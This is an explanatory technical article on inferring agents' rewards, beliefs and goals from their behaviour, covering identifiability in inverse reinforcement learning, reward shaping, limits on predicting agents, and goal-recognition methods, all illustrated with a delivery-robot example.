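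The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. A robot that has to be at the depot one step from now should take the bridge whether it works 10% or 90% of the time, because the road never gets it there in time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect agent of this kind puts no limits on the transition probabilities. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

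## What behaviour leaves undetermined, and the limits on prediction

An agent's policy contains far fewer numbers than the decision problem behind it. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 10 × 3 = 30 free numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The decision problem has 401: 40 rewards, 360 free transition probabilities (nine for each of the 40 pairs of state and action) and a discount factor. An observer with unlimited data on the agent's choices would learn the 30 numbers exactly, but most of the 401 would remain undetermined.

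If the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct, the observer can estimate them from the recorded outcomes. If the observer also knows the discount factor, only the 40 rewards remain unknown. The policy supplies only 30 numbers, which leaves one missing for each of the ten states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the missing numbers correspond to the state values V(s). An agent's choices in a state show how much better one action is than another, but not how good it is to be in that state.

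### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Take any reward function r, choose a number h(s) for each state, and define:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

The new reward function produces the same policy as the old one, whatever h is. At each step, it subtracts h of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted h of the state the agent enters. The subtraction at the next step cancels that addition, so along a trajectory only the first subtraction remains, and it depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

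For a softmax policy, the proof takes a few lines. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q − h and V − h as the solution for r_h:

$$r_h(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[V(s')-h(s')\big]=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-h(s)=Q(s,a)-h(s)$$

The terms in h(s') cancel. Subtracting h(s) from every action value in a state also lowers V(s) by h(s), so both halves of the soft Bellman equation hold. The equation has only one solution, so the shifted values are that solution. In the softmax formula, the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues named this kind of reward change potential-based reward shaping in 1999.

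At the junction, with u(depot) = 2.62 and u(market) = 1, let h equal those values at the two destinations and 0 elsewhere. The rewards at the depot and the market then become 0, while the reward is 0.8 × 2.62 = 2.10 for taking the bridge and 1 for taking the road. This robot values the drive and doesn't care where it ends up, but it takes the bridge on 75% of its runs, just like the robot that wants to reach the depot.

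Changing the transition probabilities would distinguish the two robots. If someone repaired the bridge so that it always led to the depot, and both robots knew this, the one that wants the depot would cross on 84% of its runs, while the one that enjoys the drive would still cross on 75%. Rawat and Rust point out that, in general, shaped rewards produce the same behaviour only under the original transition probabilities.

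In the extreme case h = V, the shaped reward is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals σ log π(a|s), or log π(a|s) when σ = 1. Without knowing anything about the agent's aims, an observer can write down this reward for any policy that gives every action some probability, and it always fits the behaviour perfectly. The exponentials of log π(a|s) sum to 1 in every state, so the value function under this reward is zero everywhere, the future adds nothing, and the softmax formula returns π. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the reward predicts the same behaviour whatever happens to the bridge, which is no more than a table of action frequencies would predict.

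With the transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature known, shaping is the only ambiguity left. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives:

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

Suppose r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. Subtracting this equation for r₂ from the same equation for r₁ removes the policy term and leaves r₁ = r₂ + γ Σ h(s')p(s'|s,a) − h(s), with h = V₂ − V₁, so r₁ is a shaped version of r₂. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the first proof, for economic models, in 2002. Cao and colleagues also show that, for every choice of V, exactly one reward function has those values and produces the observed policy.

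This result relies on the agent's randomness, because how often the agent chooses each action shows how much it prefers one to another. A perfect maximiser only shows which action it likes best. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer could then fit the behaviour equally well by giving the chosen action any positive reward and the others zero.

### The same choices with a different belief

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes. Suppose the robot thinks the bridge works only half the time. Its 30 bridge trips and 10 road trips still imply that it values the bridge at 1.10 more than the road, but that difference is now 0.5 u(depot) − u(market). With u(market) = 1, u(depot) is 2.10/0.5 = 4.20 instead of 2.62.

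As long as the bridge and the robot's belief stay the same, no further runs can favour either reading. The readings come apart once someone repairs the bridge and the robot knows it:

| Reading of the robot | u(depot) | Bridge use before the repair | Predicted bridge use after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes p = 0.8 | 2.62 | 75% | 84% |
| Believes p = 0.5 | 4.20 | 75% | 96% |

The distrustful robot must want the depot more to cross as often as it did, so it responds more strongly when its doubts disappear.

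Forty runs are too few for precise forecasts. Sampling error alone gives the first prediction a 95% range of 67% to 93% and the second a range of 85% to 99%. More runs over the old bridge would narrow these ranges around 84% and 96%, but an observer who assumed the wrong belief would only become more confident in the wrong forecast. Runs over the repaired bridge are much more useful for telling the two readings apart. If the observer knew the original frequencies well, 40 such runs would typically favour the correct reading by more than 20 to 1.

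### Preferences or irrationality

In all these calculations, the robot turns its preferences into choices by the softmax formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make no assumption about how an agent does this. They use "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could produce a given policy. If any planner is allowed, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

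The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
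- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

All three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Given a program for the simplest pair, a programmer can apply its planner to its reward function to get π, then add a few lines to build any of the three. The second pair works much like the reward log π(a|s), since it also makes the behaviour itself the agent's goal.

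Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A robot that wants to reach the depot and picks the best actions for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the depot and picks the worst actions for that goal. A program for one can be turned into a program for the other by adding two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

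Unlike robots with differently shaped rewards, these two robots would behave identically in every environment, so watching them after the bridge is repaired wouldn't help tell them apart. The choice between them makes no difference to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the robot, since satisfying the reversed preferences would mean keeping it away from the depot. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences in order to predict someone's behaviour and attributing preferences in order to satisfy them.

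Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable pair has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and people, and nobody has found a simple procedure for making them. *Preferences and biases the information argument* gives a shorter version of the argument, which is that "people always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

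Critics reply that a pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and the shortest description of that behaviour might involve something like wants and biases. The three artificial pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because a program for them would have to start from it. Critics also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A "law of nature" that lists every event in history would fit all observations and be nearly as short as the shortest theory that does. Defenders answer that physicists mainly want predictions, which any accurate description provides, whereas the aim here is to separate preferences from mistakes.

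The conjecture remains unproved, as the critics say, but the reversal doesn't depend on it. A strict preference for short programs might still distinguish a pair from its opposite. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability and reversing the pair adds ten bits, the shorter version is about a thousand times as probable. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the shorter version is the true one.

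An observer therefore has to make assumptions about the planner that no behaviour could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people share some of them because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One such assumption is that the planner follows a softmax policy, which rules out the reversed robot.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how accurate the observer's assumptions about the agent must be for several standard models. If the observer wrongly assumes a softmax policy based on ordinary action values, the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policies as long as, in each state, the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often. Assuming the wrong temperature does no harm by this standard, but assuming the wrong discount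 factor or transition model can lead to a reward function with the wrong optimal actions.

For example, the robot wrongly distrusted the bridge, so an observer who assumed that its beliefs were accurate put the depot's value at 1.13 instead of 3. At 1.13, the road is worth more than the bridge (1 compared with 0.90), but under the robot's real preferences the bridge is far better.

### What restores a single answer, and at what cost

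**Anchor actions.** Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. With 10 states, this supplies exactly the ten missing numbers. If a_s is the anchor action in state s, the softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation together give:

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s')$$

V is the only unknown in this equation. Kang shows that the equation has a unique solution, and the remaining rewards then follow from V and the policy.

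Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", and the junction example, where the anchor is u(market) = 1, supports their view. Changing the anchor to 0 or 2 leaves the fit perfect but moves the forecast for the repaired bridge from 84% to 80% or 87%. The observer can't check the anchor against the recorded choices, so the anchor needs some other justification. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading. It seems fair to assume that someone who has given up on a story gets nothing more from it.

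**Assuming that rewards depend only on the state** leaves 10 unknown rewards instead of 40. Fu and colleagues used this restriction in adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell an agent's behaviour from a learner's and extracts a reward from the classifier. They tested it on a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, a policy trained only to match the original behaviour failed completely, but the ant learned a new way to crawl when trained with the extracted reward.

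This method's guarantee requires deterministic outcomes, enough connections between states, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. Kang shows that the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails. The robot's rewards at the junction already depend only on where it ends up, but that isn't sufficient to identify them, because a single choice can't determine the values of two destinations.

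**Two environments.** Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by seeing the same preferences at work under two sets of transition probabilities or two discount factors. The environments have to differ enough. Write p̃ and γ̃ for the second environment's transition probabilities and discount factor. The method works if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

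holds only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. If one choice of h in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way, the original and the changed reward fit both sets of behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions, the condition consists of 40 equations in 20 unknowns, so environments that differ substantially will usually satisfy it.

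Repairing the bridge gives the observer a second environment. Before the repair, 0.8 u(depot) − u(market) = 1.10. If the robot crosses on 84% of its runs afterwards, u(depot) − u(market) = 1.62. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2 u(depot) = 0.52, so the depot is worth 2.62 and the market 1.00. The observer no longer has to guess the market's value, although the ditch's value is still fixed at 0 and σ at 1.

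This requires much more data, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies sampling errors by five. With 40 runs before the repair and 40 after it, the standard error of u(depot) is 2.8, which is larger than the estimate. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 1,260 runs in each environment. A bigger change in the environment gives a more precise estimate. If an accident had cut the bridge's reliability to 0.1 instead, 40 runs before and 40 after would have given a standard error of 0.7. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that if the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the rewards.

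The method also requires the agent's preferences to stay the same. That may be reasonable for a robot, but a person who moves to a new city may acquire new tastes.

**Different horizons.** An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so its choices show how rewards differ between actions. The choices of a patient agent with the same preferences also show how much later states matter. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. At the junction, comparing a patient and an impatient robot would separate enjoyment of the drive from the value of the destinations. It wouldn't separate the value of the depot from that of the market, because both rewards arrive after the same delay.

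This approach requires two agents who differ only in patience. A deadline can remove that requirement, since a single agent effectively becomes short-sighted as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's changing behaviour before a deadline can identify a reward function that stays the same over time. If outcomes are certain, the agent can stay where it starts, and it can reach every state within d moves, then a deadline d + 1 steps away is enough. However, the observer must know what the final state is worth to the agent, and needs enough trajectories to estimate a separate policy for each number of steps remaining.

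Assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent believes the true transition probabilities, removes 360 of the 401 unknowns. If the assumption is wrong, a second environment may not reveal the error. A robot that gave the bridge a 0.5 chance and then learned of its repair would cross on 75% of its runs before the repair and 96% after. An observer who assumed the robot had known the true figure of 0.8 before the repair would solve the two equations and get values of 10.49 for the depot and 7.30 for the market, instead of the true 4.20 and 1. The wrong values fit both sets of runs perfectly. A third environment could expose the mistake, because the two values would then have to satisfy three equations.

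When an agent's rewards are obvious, the observer can assume them and infer the agent's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the observer can infer from where they choose to serve how they think each serve affects their chances of winning.

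### Forecasts that do not depend on the reward chosen

Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits. Suppose the owner subtracts 1 from the robot's reward each time it takes the bridge. The bridge's advantage falls from 1.10 to 0.10, so bridge use falls to 52%. The observer can predict this without knowing what the market is worth, or whether the robot likes the depot or the drive. Such predictions are also possible in larger problems, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. This is because adding the same known amounts to two shaped versions of a reward leaves them shaped versions of each other, so they still produce the same policy.

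By contrast, the effect of doubling the market's value depends on u(market), which is unknown. Bridge use would stay at 75% if u(market) were 0, fall to 52% if it were 1, and fall to 29% if it were 2.

Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues and van der Laan and colleagues have identified important classes of forecasts that hold without a unique reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if several experts have linearly independent transition matrices, what an observer learns from them carries over to new environments, even if the reward function is not fully identified. An economist predicting the effect of a fixed tax may therefore need much less than a full account of what people value.

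### Bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment

All these forecasts rely on the structure of an MDP. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what remains predictable when hidden factors may influence both the situation and the outcome. They describe the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on unseen background factors. The agent, an AI system in their examples, has its own structural causal model and makes the decision with the highest expected outcome under that model. The observer sees the outcome Y, a value from 0 to 1 that the agent is trying to maximise. In IRL, the observer usually doesn't see this.

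Their main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d, its beliefs about what will follow match the truth:

$$\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)$$

Here V stands for all the variables in the model, and the hat marks the agent's beliefs. Grounding resembles rational expectations but applies only to the familiar environment, so two grounded agents can still disagree about what would happen if someone changed it. The observer also needs data on every decision, so the agent must have tried them all.

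Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model the agent might have makes that decision worse than some other. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their Theorem 1 covers an intervention that fixes some variables Z at the value z, for an agent facing circumstances c. For each decision d, write m_d for the average outcome in the recorded cases with circumstances c and Z = z, q_d for the probability of such a case, and k_d for the probability that Z has some other value. The observer can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies:

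$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+k_d}\;>\;1-\frac{(1-m_{d^*})\,q_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+k_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the worst average outcome that d could have after the intervention, given the data, and the right side is the best that d\* could have. The data show what happens in cases where Z had the value z naturally. They don't show what would happen in the other cases if someone forced Z to that value. The theorem therefore assumes the worst about those cases for d and the best for d\*, and asks whether d still wins. If there are no special circumstances c and Y is either 0 or 1, the condition reduces to:

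$$P_d(z,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,Y=0)>1$$

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Z is a blood-pressure marker:

| Patient type | Z | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
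| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

The AI knows how often each combination of Z and recovery follows each treatment. It now has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. It seems safe to predict that the AI will choose treatment 1, since that treatment has cured every patient with Z = 1, while treatment 0 has cured half of them.

But the AI might expect the second drug to change how the other patients respond. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both match everything in the table. In the first, once Z is fixed at 1, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

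The theorem shows how far apart such models can be. The smallest advantage treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The smallest advantage treatment 0 could have over treatment 1 is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. In the AI's view, treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better. Most of this range favours treatment 1, but it includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

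Different cure rates could not have changed that conclusion, because only 40% of patients had Z = 1, so the two probabilities in the condition could add up to at most 0.8. With the same cure rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of patients had Z = 1 naturally. The theorem therefore allows firm predictions mainly about conditions that were already common.

Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the truth by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI has learned to pursue a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries, they instead become −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI knows only that the mechanism behind Z has changed, and not how, each bound falls to −1, its lowest possible value, and the observer can't rule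 anything out, however much data they have. Data from several environments tighten the bounds.

Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. For Bellot and colleagues, an agent considers its decision fair if it thinks the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that the agent's behaviour can't rule out this belief or come close to confirming it.

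These limits are mathematical, and Bellot and colleagues illustrate them with a constructed example and do not test real systems. They are strict because the theorem assumes so little about the world. If Z were the patient's whole state, as an MDP would require, recovery would depend only on Z and the treatment. Treatment 1's perfect record would then also hold for patients taking the second drug, and an observer who knew the AI believed this could rule out treatment 0. The forecasts of 84% and 96% for the delivery robot rely on the same kind of assumption, that the repair changes nothing that matters to the robot except its chance of reaching the depot.

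## Recognising an agent's goal with a learned model

To infer where the robot is heading, an observer can start with a list of candidate goals and find the one that best explains the behaviour seen so far. This is called goal recognition, and it doesn't require the robot's whole reward function. The list removes most of the ambiguity of reward recovery, because each candidate specifies the value of every outcome.

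### Bayes' rule over a list of goals

Each candidate goal g has its own reward function and therefore its own policy π_g. The observer gives each goal a prior probability P(g), watches a trajectory τ, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid\tau)=\frac{P(g)\prod_t\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{g'}P(g')\prod_t\pi_{g'}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The posterior probability of a goal is proportional to its prior times the probability of the observed actions under the policy for that goal. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every goal, so they cancel. For example, once the observer has seen the robot choose the bridge, whether the robot then reaches the depot or the ditch does not change the inferred goal.

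The transition model still matters, because the observer needs it to work out each π_g. Under the depot goal, let u(depot) = 3 and u(market) = 0, and under the market goal the reverse, with σ = 1 and even priors. If p = 0.8, a robot with the depot goal values the bridge at 2.4 and the road at 0, so it takes the road with probability 1/(1 + e^2.4) = 0.083. A robot with the market goal takes the road with probability 0.953. If the observer sees the robot take the road, the depot goal is left with:

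$$P(\text{depot}\mid\text{road})=\frac{0.083}{0.083+0.953}=0.08$$

Now suppose the observer has wrongly learned that p = 0.2, perhaps from recordings made in icy weather. The observer would then expect a robot with the depot goal to value the bridge at only 0.6 and take the road with probability 0.354, so seeing the robot take the road would leave the depot goal with a probability of 27%. Taking the road is evidence against the depot goal because a robot with that goal would be giving up a good chance of reaching the depot. If the bridge hardly ever works, the robot gives up very little, so the evidence is weaker. With the wrong p, the observer would have to see three road trips in a row to lower the probability of the depot goal as much as one trip should.

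The same mistake does almost no harm if the robot takes the bridge. The depot goal then has a probability of 95% with p = 0.8 and 93% with p = 0.2, because a robot with the market goal has no reason to cross the bridge at either value of p. Ordinary sampling error also has little effect. The 30 recorded crossings give a rough 95% interval for p of 0.66 to 0.94, and across that interval the depot goal's probability after a road trip falls only from 11% to 6%.

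If the robot itself thinks that the bridge works only one time in five, 27% is the right answer, whatever the bridge's true record.

### When someone supplies the model

Baker and colleagues call this computation inverse planning. Planning finds actions that achieve a given goal, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. In their version, the observer knows the maze, solves its MDP once for each goal, and uses the resulting softmax policies as the likelihood of the observed actions.

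An experiment tested whether people reason in the same way. Sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a grid towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the dot's way, and in some grids it had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

When the wall was solid and the dot went round it, viewers rated A and B about equally likely, since the path was close to the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap and the dot took the same path, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. That judgement depends on a route the dot never took, so it requires a model of the maze.

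The best model's predictions, which allow for the agent occasionally changing its goal, correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and then judged the dot's goal at an earlier point, and the correlation was 0.95. For a model with a single fixed goal, the correlations were 0.82 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second.

These figures support inverse planning less strongly than they seem to, because a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move scored 0.96 and 0.91. The two made similar predictions on most trials. Better evidence comes from trials where the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest move fitted A and B equally well. In the examples Baker and colleagues show, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, while the crude rule predicted almost equal ratings. These results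 measure agreement with people's judgements, not accuracy in finding the agent's true goal.

Ramírez and Geffner developed a method called plan recognition as planning in 2009 and 2010. It uses a planner, a general-purpose program that takes a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and looks for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Polyvyanyy, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Goal Recognition Using Off-The-Shelf Process Mining Techniques*, explain how this yields a likelihood. For each candidate goal, the recogniser compares the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan that doesn't. A later version by Masters and Sardina uses a simpler comparison. Write c(g,τ) for the cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions, and c(g) for the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind. With even priors:

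$$P(g\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,[c(g,\tau)-c(g)]}}{\sum_{g'}e^{-\beta\,[c(g',\tau)-c(g')]}}$$

The cost difference for a goal g is zero if the agent has wasted no effort in heading for g. Polyvyanyy and colleagues illustrate this on an 11-by-11 grid where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The lowest-cost walk to one of the goals costs 12.07. With β = 1, a sensible walk costing 12.66 gets a weight of e^−0.59 = 0.56, and an erratic one costing 15.49 gets 0.03. Masters and Sardina also lower β if the agent has been inefficient for every goal, which moves the probabilities closer together.

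The formula resembles a softmax policy, but it scores whole plans instead of single actions. Classical planners also assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, so they are less suited to problems where an action can fail, such as crossing a bridge that fails one time in five. The main practical objections are that an expert has to write the action descriptions and that the recogniser has to rerun the planner for every goal as new observations arrive.

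### Learning the maze before watching the teacher

The obvious way to do without the expert is to learn the transition probabilities and then proceed as before. Verma and Rao did this in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (2005), using a simulated imitator in a 7-by-7 maze with three possible goals. Moves sometimes ended in a neighbouring square or left the imitator where it was.

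The imitator explored the maze before it saw any teacher. On each trial it picked a starting square and a goal, then either moved at random or followed the plan most likely to succeed according to its current estimates. Over time it moved at random less often. It counted where each move led and updated its transition probabilities from the counts. Whenever a plan reached the goal, the imitator recorded the actions in its policy for that goal. The errors in both the transitions and the policies fell to zero, but the policies improved only after the transitions were nearly right, because plans based on bad estimates rarely reached the goal.

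The imitator then watched a teacher and computed the posterior probability of each goal, using its own policies in place of the teacher's. In one run, the teacher's recorded path was noisy, included a detour and stopped short of the goal. The imitator still identified the most likely goal and went there without copying the detour. In another run, the teacher was out of sight part of the time and the imitator had to keep pace with it. The imitator weighted its policy for each goal by that goal's current probability, which let it keep making progress while the goal was still uncertain.

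Verma and Rao report these two runs as illustrations and give no accuracy rates. Because the imitator tries the actions itself, the design avoids the coverage problem that affects learning from a purposeful agent. However, the imitator has to assume that the teacher moves through the maze the same way it does and has accurate beliefs about the maze. In the bridge example, an observer who estimated p by driving a better robot across would get the wrong value for the robot being observed.

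### Learning action values for each goal

A recogniser can also work without a transition model. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) presented GRAQL, which learns a separate table of action values Q_g for each candidate goal. It learns by trial and error using Q-learning, which updates Q(s,a) after every action, shifting it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The program generates its training data by practising in a simulator, with 500 runs per goal, and uses no data from the observed agent until recognition begins.

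GRAQL can score a new trajectory in several ways. The simplest adds up Q_g(s,a) over the observed steps and picks the goal with the highest total. Another turns Q_g into a policy and measures how far the observed actions depart from it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the form used by Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, this score is:

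$$D_g(\tau)=-\sum_t\log\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This divergence is the negative logarithm of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so when the goals have equal priors, the goal with the smallest divergence also has the highest posterior probability.

Amado and colleagues call their policies softmax policies, but they make each action's probability proportional to Q rather than to the exponential of Q. Suppose that, from a square on an open grid, one of four moves leads towards the goal and each of the other three adds two steps to the journey. With γ = 0.9, each wrong move has 0.81 times the Q-value of the right one, so the policy takes the right one only 29% of the time. Such a policy can still rank the goals correctly, but it understates the evidence from each observed step.

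Amado and colleagues compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser on three kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and moving around a grid. They used ten problems of each kind, each with four deliberately similar goals. The table gives F-scores, which are higher when the recogniser names the true goal more often and names fewer wrong goals alongside it. A perfect score is 1.

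| Share of steps seen | Blocks: GRAQL (KL) | Blocks: planner | Hanoi: GRAQL (KL) | Hanoi: planner | Grid: GRAQL (KL) | Grid: planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

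Each cell covers ten problems, so one problem can change a score by about 0.1, and small differences mean little. The large differences are mostly because the planner-based recogniser often can't tell the goals apart and returns several. When it had seen 10% of the steps in the blocks puzzle, it returned the true goal in nine problems out of ten, but only a quarter of the goals it returned were right.

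GRAQL does surprisingly well with 10% of the steps, which is typically a single step. But Amado and colleagues removed steps at random, so the remaining one might come from right beside the goal. GRAQL also used the state at that step, whereas the planner-based recogniser uses only actions. With only the actions, scored by total value, GRAQL still did well on the blocks and Hanoi puzzles, but its precision on the grid dropped to 0.23, about what guessing among four goals would give.

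Detours can also cause GRAQL to infer the wrong goal. When the agent made two moves off course and two to get back, and the recogniser saw half the steps, the KL score on the blocks puzzle fell from 1.00 to 0.40. Adding up the action values instead gave a score of 0.90 under the same conditions.

### Using records of past behaviour

Polyvyanyy and colleagues developed a method for recognising goals when there is no simulator to practise in, as with a household's sensor log or a council's file of permit applications. The method needs only traces of past behaviour, sorted by the goal each one achieved. They adapted it from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their computer records.

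For each goal, a standard algorithm turns the past traces into a Petri net, a diagram of which steps can follow which. The net allows the recorded sequences and some sensible extensions, such as going round a loop a different number of times. The recogniser then aligns a new trace with each net as closely as it can. A step that fits the net costs nothing, and a step that doesn't fit has a cost c. The total misfit for goal g is:

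$$\omega_g=\phi+\lambda^{m}\sum_{i}i^{\delta}c_i$$

Here i is a step's position in the trace, so later misfits count for more, and m is the number of consecutive misfits at the end of the trace. The constants φ, λ and δ are adjustable. On the 11-by-11 grid, the first three moves of the erratic walk fit the net for goal A and the next two do not. With φ = 0, λ = 2 and δ = 1, the misfit for these five moves is 2² × (4 + 5) = 36.

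The probability of a goal g is proportional to exp(−βω_g), where ω_g is the goal's misfit and β = 1/(1 + the smallest misfit of any goal). If there are only two goals, and one fits perfectly while the other has a misfit of 4, the first gets a probability of 98%. If their misfits are 36 and 40, the first gets only 53%, because behaviour that fits neither goal's net well gives little reason to favour one over the other.

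With six past walks per goal, the recogniser ranked the true goal first or tied for first throughout the sensible walk. On the erratic walk, it ranked other goals higher at first and identified the right one only towards the end. Polyvyanyy and colleagues also applied the method to real records of building permits, environmental permits and people's daily activities. A later journal article, *Fast and accurate data-driven goal recognition using process mining techniques*, reports high accuracy across many synthetic and real domains, comparable with that of leading methods that need more knowledge. *Evidence-Based Goal Recognition Using Process Mining Techniques* applies the approach to a powered artificial arm, which must infer its wearer's intended pose from muscle signals and movement. In tests that included people using the system, the approach outperformed standard classifiers.

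A net built from past traces, like a table of action frequencies, can't be recomputed to account for a repaired bridge, so the observer would have to collect new traces. *Adaptive goal recognition using process mining techniques* studies when to relearn as the environment changes, and finds that a few well-timed updates can keep performance consistently high.

### Learning the agent's habits

Inverse planning, plan recognition as planning and GRAQL all assume that the agent takes a roughly efficient route. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example where this assumption isn't enough to identify the goal. Someone's grocery shop is to the northeast and their workplace is to the southeast. They could reach the shop equally quickly by going north or east first, but they always go north first, to walk through a park. If they set off east one morning, a recogniser that considers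 only efficiency can't tell whether they are going to the shop or to work, while a neighbour who knows their habits would guess work.

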